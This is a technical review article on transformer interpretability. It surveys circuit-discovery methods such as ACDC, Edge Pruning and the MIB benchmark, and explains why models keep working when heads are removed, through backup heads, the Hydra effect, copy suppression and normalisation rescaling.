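The 34-connection circuit closely resembles the one researchers had proposed by hand. But both have a negative logit difference, meaning they give wrong names higher logits than the right one. Agreement with an earlier circuit therefore doesn't guarantee that the kept connections can do the task.

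The 258-connection circuit has a larger logit difference than the intact model. This can happen when the search leaves out connections that lower the logit difference. Conmy and colleagues used an early version of ACDC to maximise the logit difference on IOI. The logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 within a single run, compared with 3.55 for the intact model. They therefore prefer KL divergence, which penalises any departure from the model's predictions, including an improvement.

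The result also depends on what replaces a removed connection's signal. The researchers scored how well ACDC separates the connections of the hand-built IOI circuit from all others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. ACDC scored 0.87 when the replacements were signals from altered prompts and 0.54 when they were zeros.

### Learning which connections to keep

ACDC needs at least one run of the model for every connection, which is too slow for large models. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the choice of connections as a training problem instead. Their method gives each connection from a writer $j$ to a reader $i$ a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, called a mask, and computes the reader's input as

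$$\sum_j \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \big)$$

where $y_j$ is what the writer produces in the current run and $\tilde{y}_j$ is what it produced on the altered prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the connection and a mask of 0 replaces its signal completely. Values in between mix the two signals, which lets gradient descent adjust all the masks at once while the model's own weights stay fixed. The training loss combines the KL divergence from the intact model with a penalty that pushes the share of removed connections towards a target. At the end, the method rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

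This takes more memory than an ordinary run. Each reader receives its own mixture of signals, so the model has to store all earlier outputs separately instead of adding them into one shared residual stream. Bhaskar and colleagues also gave every component a mask that can switch off all its outgoing connections at once. Without these extra masks, they had trouble getting the search down to a small number of connections.

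"Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning" compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and with edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients. Each method had to keep about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's connections on a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | |
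| Edge attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

ACDC's circuit does worse than choosing at random between the two names, which would give a divergence of about 0.69. With only 1.2% of the connections, Edge Pruning matched an ACDC circuit that needed 3.2%. The methods were much closer on IOI with a single template. Edge Pruning probably does better on harder versions because its masks adapt to one another, whereas edge attribution patching scores each connection as if all the others were intact, and ACDC never revisits an early decision.

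Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether the connections in a circuit matter to the model it came from. They removed each one separately, once from the circuit and once from the intact model, and compared the damage. Connections that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, in nearly the same proportion. Removing some of the others had no measurable effect on the model but a small effect on the circuit. Redundancy would produce this result, because the intact model still has the substitutes that the search removed from the circuit.

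### From GPT-2 small to 13 billion parameters

Edge Pruning also works on CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate logical expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". Bhaskar and colleagues searched for one circuit with prompts that explained the task in words, and for another with prompts that gave three solved examples. Each search used 32 high-end graphics processors for about 35 hours.

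| Connections kept | Number | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Example circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Those in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit keeps less than 0.04% of the connections and loses no more than 2.75 percentage points of accuracy on the prompts it was built for. But accuracy overstates how closely the circuit matches the model. With instructions, the two give the same answer on only 90% of the prompts. If both always answer "True" or "False", only the model is right on about 6.4% of the prompts, and only the circuit is right on about 3.6%.

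Even a circuit of about a thousand connections is hard to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues picked out one small piece of it, a V-connection between two heads. The earlier head attends from an operator, such as "or", to the expression before it. The later head attends from the next operand back to the operator and reads what the earlier head put there. Together, the two heads could compute the value of the whole expression, but the researchers did not test this with further interventions.

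### Results on a shared benchmark

Comparisons between methods used to depend on each study's own choice of tasks and measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. For each circuit, it computes the faithfulness

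$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{intact model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference between the right answer to the prompt and the right answer to its altered version. A circuit that reproduces the model's logit difference scores 1. Each method has to supply circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and the benchmark then averages over sizes in two ways. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the average of $f$, so it rewards circuits that do the task well, even better than the model. CMD (circuit-model distance) is the average distance of $f$ from 1, so it rewards circuits that behave like the model, and 0 is best.

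In the original comparison, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average. Scoring whole components did poorly, because keeping one component means keeping all its outgoing connections. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition held later in 2025 on the same benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods. The table gives results on IOI.

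| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Stable connections only | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
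| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

Mondorf and colleagues got the best CPR scores by averaging the connection scores of three gradient methods and a form of Edge Pruning that starts from gradient scores. Nikankin and colleagues had especially strong CMD scores (lower is better). Because a connection can help on some prompts and hurt on others, they filtered out connections whose scores changed sign when they resampled the prompts. Neither approach was best in every test. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the filtered circuits had a CMD of 0.45, while plain edge attribution patching had 0.09.

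The CMD scores for GPT-2 small are so close to zero that they hardly separate the methods, and they are little help in judging very small circuits. A method that failed completely with 2% of the connections or fewer and matched the model perfectly with 5% or more would still score about 0.03. Random circuits score 0.75, roughly what the formula gives if a random half of the connections preserves none of the behaviour.

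Cutting each connection separately does not always give the best results, which is surprising because it measures exactly what the gradient methods only estimate. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since the method is slow. They also point to a deeper problem, that the effect of cutting one connection may not predict the effect of cutting many together. In a model they trained to contain a known IOI circuit, ranking connections by their separate effects identified the circuit less well than ranking them at random.

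Which connections are enough also depends on what replaces the others. Li and Janson report that optimal ablation, which replaces each removed signal with the least harmful constant, yields smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier replacements. On the benchmark, edge attribution patching with such constants had a CMD of 0.30 for IOI in GPT-2 small, ten times its CMD with signals from altered prompts. Mueller and colleagues expected such a result because the benchmark uses altered prompts to knock out everything outside the circuit. Mueller and colleagues also fitted the constants separately, while Li and Janson learn them together with the circuit.

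More recent work questions whether one circuit per task is the right goal. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the usual procedure is to keep the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reaches a faithfulness of about 80%. This procedure doesn't check whether the model handles all the prompts in the same way, and it can return only one circuit. This could be a problem even for IOI, where Franco and colleagues found different routes depending on which name comes first. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) starts from a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and counts a component as part of the task's circuit only if it appears in a chosen share of those circuits.

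### Why the other connections are not idle

If 1,041 connections are enough for CodeLlama-13B to evaluate logical expressions, it is tempting to conclude that the other 3.87 million do nothing. The same experiment shows why this would be a mistake. With solved examples in the prompt, the instruction circuit reaches only 74.5%, compared with 87.25% for the circuit built for such prompts. That circuit contains 811 connections that the instruction circuit leaves out, and at least some of them must matter once the prompt changes, even though the task is the same. (Some of the difference between the circuits may be arbitrary, because each search can choose freely among substitutes.)

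A connection is useful only on texts where the earlier component writes information that the later one can use. In GPT-2 small, for example, head 5.5 sends the S-inhibition heads information about a repeated name. The Greater-Than task has no repeated name, but the MLP in layer 8 relies on the same head. A search on either task could drop the connection that the other one needs. The same is true of single weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

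Small circuits for single tasks can add up to most of the model's connections. If each task needed a random 3.5% of the connections, fifty tasks would together use 83% of them, and a hundred would use 97%. Real circuits share more connections than random sets do, so the total would grow more slowly, but GPT-2 small has to predict far more than a hundred kinds of text.

A small circuit also works partly because of the connections outside it, which still carry whatever the original and altered prompts have in common. In IOI, this includes the sentence structure and the fact that a name should come next, so the kept connections only have to supply what differs. Since the logit difference compares only the two names, a circuit can also score well even if it can no longer produce a sensible sentence. Turner, Wu and Batson removed connections across all text, which is a much harder test.

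### Models trained to have few connections

Circuits might be easier to find in a model that has few connections to begin with. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes models in which training forces most of the weights to zero. Their circuits consist of individual nonzero weights, which are much finer units than the connections between heads.

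Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit for each of several simple tasks, in a sparse model and in an ordinary one with a similar loss on general text. On average, the circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller. More accurate circuits needed more connections. Knocking out only the few units in a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

Sparse models have to be trained from scratch, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists unstable training and poor scalability as the method's main limitations. To learn about existing models, researchers can train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with linear maps that translate between their internal signals. The two are trained so that a combination of layers from both models still predicts text well.

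*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from a trained model and trains it further with a penalty on attention between positions, while holding the loss on general text at its original level. Each head then attends to only a few positions. This resembles a permanent attention knockout more than the removal of a connection between two heads.

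The unchanged loss shows that a model can do without much of its attention after further training. The original model may still have used that attention, because further training changes the weights and can shift its function to other parts of the model. Draye and colleagues leave open whether a penalty from the start of training would lead to simpler circuits, and they applied the method mainly to attention.

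Drori (2026) found that small circuits in sparse models can also be unfaithful, meaning that they perform the task without reflecting how the full model performs it. For example, suppose head A adds 3 to the right name's lead, a later head B reads A's output and subtracts 3, and head C adds another 3. The full model's lead is 3, and a circuit containing only A matches it exactly. Yet removing A from the full model leaves the lead at 3, because B's contribution disappears too, while removing C reduces the lead to zero.

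Gao and colleagues' check would catch this circuit, because knocking out A does not harm the full model. It would miss a circuit whose parts are all necessary in the full model but behave differently once the rest of the model is knocked out. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for Edge Pruning, since a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent its computations.

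Searching for a circuit can create a mechanism that the model never learned, because choosing what to keep is a form of training. Conmy and colleagues tested for this by shuffling a model's weights within each layer, which destroys whatever it has learned. They then searched both the trained and shuffled models for circuits that reproduced the trained model's predictions. All the methods did much better on the trained model. But a method that learns masks for whole components, an older relative of Edge Pruning, also made progress on the shuffled one, especially when it replaced what it removed with zeros. This method may therefore also add something of its own to the circuits it finds in trained models.

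*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* examined one of the models from Gao and colleagues and a sparse and an ordinary model from Drori, with Pythia 70M as a control. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, which was not true of the ordinary models. This makes sparse models easier to read weight by weight, but it doesn't answer Drori's objection, which is about what happens when researchers isolate a few of those weights.

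### Different circuits for the same task

When a search returns one small circuit, others may work too. In a formal study of simple models, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that different circuits can each account for the same behaviour. The evidence from GPT-2 small is mixed. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning 12 times on each of three tasks, with different random starting points, and the circuits were about equally faithful each time. For most pairs of circuits, 50% to 70% of the connections found in at least one of the two were in both. Two circuits of the same size with that overlap share about two thirds to four fifths of their connections.

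But similar searches may simply prefer similar solutions. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for circuits with little in common. They used a method that learns masks and sets every removed signal to zero, so the kept connections must do the task without help from altered prompts. The search favours sets that perform the task, contain few connections and leave the rest of the model unable to perform it. After finding one set, the researchers added a penalty for reusing its connections and searched again. They found these two sets for IOI in GPT-2 small:

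| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Connections kept | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all connections | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy with only this set | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with everything except this set | 46.20% | 45.80% |

Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The sets share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in either. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce, even though the search penalised overlap. Chen, Jin and colleagues describe it as close to chance, but some connections may be harder to replace than others.

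As the search continued to 20 such sets, the number of connections that appeared in at least one set kept growing, while the number common to all of them kept falling. The researchers also found a set of only three connections. They could still find good circuits after excluding any one of the three, so even these are not indispensable.

The last row of the table is puzzling because set B does the task perfectly on its own, yet the model performs no better than chance when set A is removed, which leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections in place along with about 30,000 others. Either B needs the 96 connections it shares with A, or the other 30,000 interfere with B once A's signals are gone. Either way, the model's failure without A isn't evidence that only A could do the task. The search also selects for this failure, so the failure is weaker evidence that the model normally uses A.

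Chen, Jin and colleagues distinguish their result from the backup name movers because they think the alternative circuits exist side by side in normal operation. They argue that such alternatives should be expected in a large network, because the number of possible circuits grows so fast with the network's size. GPT-2 small has more than $10^{2000}$ sets of 1,158 connections, so it would be remarkable if only one worked.

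But a model with 96% of its connections set to zero is not operating normally. The experiment shows that each set can do the task alone, but not that the intact model relies on both. The three-connection set, for example, can't contain the route that Wang and colleagues traced, which passes through at least three heads in turn and so needs at least four connections from input to output. The set must produce the right answer in some other way.

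These results show that a set of connections can't be called "the" pathway for a task just because it is enough by itself. The evidence from cuts in the intact model still holds. Path patching showed that the intact model uses the connections from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, whether or not another set could replace them.

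## Why can a model keep working after an important part is removed?

As Wang and colleagues found, GPT-2 small does the IOI task almost as well without its three name-mover heads. An effect this small has four possible explanations:

- The removed part was idle and did nothing on these texts.
- It had a duplicate, another part that did the same work all along.
- It had a backup, a later part that responded to the loss by taking over the work.
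- It had an opponent, a later part that worked against it and stopped once there was nothing left to oppose.

Only an idle part is unimportant, but a single knockout can give the same result in all four cases.

### Telling the four apart

Removing parts in pairs gives more information. If $D(A)$ is the damage from removing part $A$ alone and $D(A,B)$ is the damage from removing both $A$ and $B$, the interaction between them is

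$$I(A,B) = D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B)$$

Suppose two previous-token heads send parallel signals to the keys of an induction head, and each signal raises the attention score of "sat" by 4 relative to the only other position. With both signals, "sat" receives 99.97% of the attention. Removing either signal lowers this by 1.8 percentage points, to 98.2%, while removing both lowers it by 50 points, to 50%. The interaction is 50 − 1.8 − 1.8 = 46.4 points, so nearly all the damage appears only when both signals are gone. The same calculation gives an interaction of 57.5 points (72.9 − 1.9 − 13.5) between head 4.11 and the 24 other heads in Wang's experiment on linked heads.

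Whether two heads interact depends on the measure. Suppose each head directly adds 2 to the logit difference between the correct token and its only competitor. The heads have no interaction in the logit difference, because their contributions add, but they have an interaction of 0.46 nats in the loss. A duplicate can mask the effect of removing a part only if something nonlinear, such as a softmax, lies between the two parts and the measure.

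A positive interaction shows that $A$ is not idle, but $B$ could still be a duplicate, a backup or an opponent. Researchers can distinguish these cases by removing $A$ while freezing $B$ at its output from the intact model. The table shows simple versions of the four cases. Damage is the drop in the logit difference, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Case | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Interaction | Remove A, freeze B |
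|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle: A does nothing and B adds 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicate: a later head adds 3 if it gets a signal from A or B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Backup: A adds 3, and B adds 3 only if A is missing | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Opponent: A adds 3, and B reads A's output and subtracts 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If $B$ is a backup or an opponent, freezing it reveals the damage because $B$ can no longer respond to the removal. Removing $B$ alone then distinguishes the two cases, since the model does better if $B$ was an opponent.

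It is harder to show that a part is idle, because removing it may do damage only when a certain other part is also removed, and that combination may not have been tested. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and even testing them all could miss a head that matters. If three heads are duplicates of one another, removing any two does no damage, so every pair among them has an interaction of zero.

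### Early experiments on removing heads

Researchers noticed that models can work without many of their heads, and good explanations came later. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, studied a model that translates English into French. Its encoder, the half that reads the English sentence, has six layers of 16 heads. They set the output of each of these 96 heads to zero, one at a time, and measured the BLEU score, which rates how similar a translation is to human ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

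Removing any one head lowered the score by at most 0.53 points from the intact model's 36.05. Only eight heads made a statistically significant difference when removed, and removing four of these improved the score.

They then removed all but the best head in one layer at a time. For most layers, one head was enough. But in the last layer of the attention that links the translation to the English sentence, keeping only one head lowered the score by at least 13.5 points.

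Removing heads across the whole model had a similar limit. Michel and colleagues could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and about 40% of those in BERT, a model for classifying text, without noticeable harm. Removing more caused performance to drop sharply, even though most of the heads had seemed dispensable when removed one at a time.

A smaller translation model became more tolerant of lost heads as it trained. When heads were removed after the first one or two passes through the training data, performance fell in proportion to the number removed. From the tenth pass onwards, the model kept 85% to 90% of its BLEU score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

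Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a much larger share. They gave each encoder head in an English-to-Russian translation model a gate that training could close, and penalised open gates. Closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15 points, and training removed the heads with recognisable roles last. This result isn't directly comparable with Michel and colleagues', because here training could adapt the remaining heads to the removals.

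Some heads may be surplus. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) describes a simplified model in which the input contains a fixed number of hidden features. With two modified forms of softmax, the model needs about one head per feature, and removing the rest does little harm. Real language models have no known, fixed number of features, so this result shows only that surplus heads can arise.

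In their review of this work, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out that when heads interact, a head's importance depends on which others are present. The 2019 experiments measured the final score but not how the remaining heads responded, so they can't distinguish idle heads from heads that others duplicate, back up or oppose.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

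The IOI study, which identified the backup name movers, was one of the first to look at the response itself.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a much larger model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays, and measured the effect of each layer on the logit of the model's top answer in two ways:

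1. For the direct effect, they multiplied the layer's output by the unembedding matrix, keeping the normalisation scale fixed.
2. For the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts, let the later layers respond, and measured the change in the same logit.

The total effect of removing a layer should normally be at least as large as the direct effect, because later layers may also need the information that the removed layer supplied. In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect was smaller.

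To find out why, McGrath and colleagues remeasured every later layer's direct effect after each removal. In one example, when they removed the attention heads in layer 18, the heads in layer 20 contributed much more to the right answer. Most other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

Many later MLPs also changed, lowering the logit of the top answer less after the removal than they had in the intact model. These MLPs are not backups, because they only subtract less from the logit and add nothing new to it.

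The two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. Other attention layers accounted for more of the response to removing an early layer than to removing a later one. When layer 23 of 32 was removed, almost all of the response came from MLPs subtracting less.

### Copy suppression

Attention heads can also counteract each other. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes heads that lower a token's score if earlier components already predict it and it appears earlier in the text. The two negative name movers in the IOI circuit behave this way. They attend to "Mary" because the name movers have written "Mary" to the residual stream, and then make "Mary" less likely.

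If the name movers are removed, the negative name movers get a weaker signal to attend to "Mary" and so suppress it less. Part of the apparent backup behaviour in IOI is therefore a by-product of copy suppression.

The signal from the name movers reaches the negative name movers through their queries, which is called Q-composition. Cutting only those connections should raise the logit difference, because the name movers would still write "Mary" to the output and the negative name movers would suppress it less. Removing the name movers themselves also weakens this suppression, but it takes away their contribution to "Mary" too, so the two effects partly cancel.

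### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair also happens on ordinary text when only one head is missing. They studied seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families, with up to seven billion parameters, and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. Their measure is

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta DE$$

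where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect on it. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Each head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so the experiments focused on the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of all seven models showed self-repair on these tokens. The repair was usually partial, so removing a head still lowered the logit.

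The model's compensation for the loss also varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens it more than made up for the loss, and the right token's logit rose. For head 20.14 of Pythia 410M, the direct effect could be large but had no clear relation to the change in the logit. An average such as "the model repairs 70% of the loss" may therefore not describe what happens on a typical token.

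### Repair by rescaling

Some of this repair happens without any later head or MLP responding. In the Pythia models, a layer's heads and MLP read the same input, so only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after the last layer's heads. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair for those heads.

The cause is the normalisation step, which strengthens the remaining signals when a removal shortens the residual stream. Removing a head that helps predict the right token tends to do this, because other components often write in the same direction. If $S$ is the divisor before the removal and $S'$ the divisor after it, then for a head in the last layer

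$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, instead of the −0.5 it would change by if the scale stayed the same. So a 2% change in scale appears to repair more than half of the loss.

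Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of head 11.2 in Pythia 160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank in 90.66% of cases when they used output from other texts, 98.75% when they used an average, and 100% when they used zero. Across models and layers, rescaling made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this figure a rough guide, partly because they had to limit the share for each token to between 0% and 100% to avoid extreme values.

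The figure probably overstates how much rescaling helps the model's predictions. In the example above, suppose the strongest rival has a logit of 13, to which the head contributes nothing. The smaller divisor raises the rival's logit too, from 13 to 13.26. The right token leads by 2 in the intact model. With the head removed, it would lead by 1.5 without rescaling and leads by 1.53 with it. Rescaling therefore restores more than half of what the right token's logit lost, but only 6% of what its lead lost.

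### Neurons that subtract less

Rushing and Nanda also examined neurons in the MLPs. If a head adds 1 to the right token's logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the head's direct effect is 1, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. The formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair, even though the neuron has only stopped subtracting.

A few neurons can account for much of an MLP's response. In Llama 7B, for example, the neuron that compensated most for the loss of head 30.8, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The researchers picked the top neuron separately in each case, which favours large values. These neurons usually had a negative effect that became less negative when the head was removed.

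The neurons that make up for a removed head vary from token to token, so a fixed list of backup neurons would explain little of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda removed head 10.11 of Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. They also suspect that about 40% of the neurons in the last layer change slightly, in ways that mostly cancel.

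### Layers that correct the one before

Layers often partly oppose each other even when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compares what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the model tends to add a vector that points partly opposite to the one added by the previous layer. The average cosine similarity between these vectors is about −0.2, whereas unrelated 4,096-dimensional vectors would have a similarity close to zero.

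To test whether a layer was responding to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues changed only how much of the earlier layer's output it received. Doubling that output made the next layer write more strongly in the opposite direction. Removing it often made the next layer write in the same direction as the missing output, especially early in the model. A layer that normally counteracts the previous layer's output can therefore also act as a backup when that output is missing. The researchers caution that the two responses may come from different mechanisms, and that a model never receives such inputs in normal use.

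The correction is selective. Patrawala and colleagues used derivatives to estimate how a layer responds to small changes in each direction. Among the directions in which the previous layer wrote most, the next layer almost completely reversed some and strengthened others by about half. They suggest that one layer adds several possible interpretations of a token and the next removes those that don't fit the context, but did not test this.

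These corrections make self-repair harder to measure. A layer's direct effect includes everything the layer writes, even what the next layer would erase anyway. The total effect of removing the layer can therefore be smaller than its direct effect even if the model has repaired nothing.

### Finding backups by removing two things

A search of the intact model can't find a perfect backup, because the backup has no effect until something else is missing. Suppose $q$ is 1 if the main heads are present and 0 if they are missing, $b$ is the backup's signal, normally 1, and the right name's lead is

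$$3\,\big[q + (1 - q)\,b\big]$$

With $q = 1$, the lead is 3 for any value of $b$, so removing the backup does not change it. The gradient with respect to $b$ is zero, as it is for an idle head. With $q = 0$, removing the backup lowers the lead by 3.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this into a search method that starts from a set of main heads chosen by the researcher:

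1. Remove each other head from the intact model, and measure how much the predictions change.
2. Remove the main heads together, and take the damaged model as the new starting point.
3. Remove each other head from the damaged model, and measure the change again.
4. Rank the heads by how much their effect has grown.

Their measure of change is twice the effectiveness score that Turner, Wu and Batson use for single weights.

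The method also accounts for groups of duplicates that testing heads in pairs would miss. The change in a head's effect on the logits equals the sum of all its interactions with the main heads. With three main heads, this sum has seven terms: the head's interaction with each main head, with each pair of them, and with all three. The method measures the sum directly, so it needs only two runs per candidate head. Scoring GPT-2 small took under six seconds on one graphics processor.

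In one version of the indirect object identification (IOI) test, removing the three name mover heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all 11 heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

The next table shows how well different rankings find the eight backup heads among the 141 candidates. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

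| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Effect of removal from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removal after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two | 0.941 |

Subtracting the effect in the intact model makes a large difference because it discounts heads that already mattered there. Gong and colleagues also tried removing other sets of three heads instead of the name movers. These sets were at similar depths and did similar damage, but the score fell to 0.40, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged. When they kept the normalisation divisors at their values from the intact model, the score rose to 0.983, and the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth. Rescaling therefore explains little of the backup behaviour in this task.

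The freezing test confirms that the backups help. With the name movers missing, freezing the eight known backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the logit difference by another 0.57. Their direct contribution had grown by 1.11, about twice as much, so other components probably made up some of the difference. Freezing the method's eight top-ranked heads instead lowered the logit difference by 0.90, which suggests that the original list of backups was incomplete. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

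The evidence outside this example is weaker. Gong and colleagues ran 12 tests on four kinds of heads, comparing the growth score with the damage from freezing each head. The two were positively related in 11 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In all eight other models, adding the selected induction heads to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the model's next strongest induction heads in only five. The method also tests whole heads rather than connections, although the same comparison could show which connections become important after researchers cut another one.

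### Cutting attention instead of removing heads

Removing a head can have little effect because the head carries signals that work against each other. *Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) studied Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions. Each option has a name and a description, such as "billing" and a sentence about which requests count as billing. The model reads each option's score from a special marker token in front of that option.

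To see whether the model relies on an option's name or its description, they moved each name to another option's description. The right choice was still the option with the right description, but their fine-tuned version of Laya often followed the name. They then compared two ways of stopping this. An attention knockout blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17. Head removal took the heads that seemed to contribute most to the problem and replaced their outputs with their average outputs. They chose the heads using two types of question and tested the removal on two others.

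| Intervention | Follows the name | Accuracy with names in place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Attention knockout, layers 14 to 17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Top 10 heads removed | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Top 40 heads removed | 40.6% | 74.7% |
| Top 80 heads removed | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| 80 random heads removed | 66.8% | 85.2% |

(The accuracy column covers all four types of question.)

The attention knockout had a larger effect than removing any tested set of heads, with almost no loss of accuracy. It affects all 64 heads in the four layers but blocks only one function of each. Removing 80 heads also disabled their other functions, and accuracy fell below half.

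Duplication explains why no single head mattered much. Removing any one of the 448 heads had an effect of at most 8.8 percentage points. Opposing effects also seem to matter, because the same layers attend to the descriptions too. When Khan and colleagues blocked attention to the descriptions in layers 14 to 17, the model followed the name in 90.6% of cases, up from 75.0%.

The difference is clearest in layer 16. Blocking attention to the names in this layer alone reduced name-following by 41.2 points, but removing all 16 of its heads reduced it by less than five points. Removing the heads takes away information from both the name and the description, and the two losses can largely cancel.

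Khan and colleagues found the same opposition in a model trained to ignore misleading names. It followed the name in only 11.2% of cases, and blocking attention to the names lowered this slightly, to 4.7%. Blocking attention to the descriptions raised name-following to between 56% and 58% in this model and a similar one, so both models still use the names, but the descriptions normally outweigh them.

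One reason for caution is that softmax redistributes the blocked attention to other positions, including the description, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger description signal and not just from losing the name. The questions were also synthetic, and the experiments cover only one architecture, in which tokens can attend in both directions, unlike in GPT-2.

### Why would training produce backups?

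A model in normal use never loses a head, so it is not obvious why it would have a spare. Wang and colleagues suggested dropout as an explanation. This training method randomly sets some of a network's internal signals to zero at each step, which encourages the network not to rely on any one of them. GPT-2's design includes dropout.

The Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied showed the Hydra effect even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. Dropout may still strengthen the backups in GPT-2, because the two models differ too much for a comparison to rule this out.

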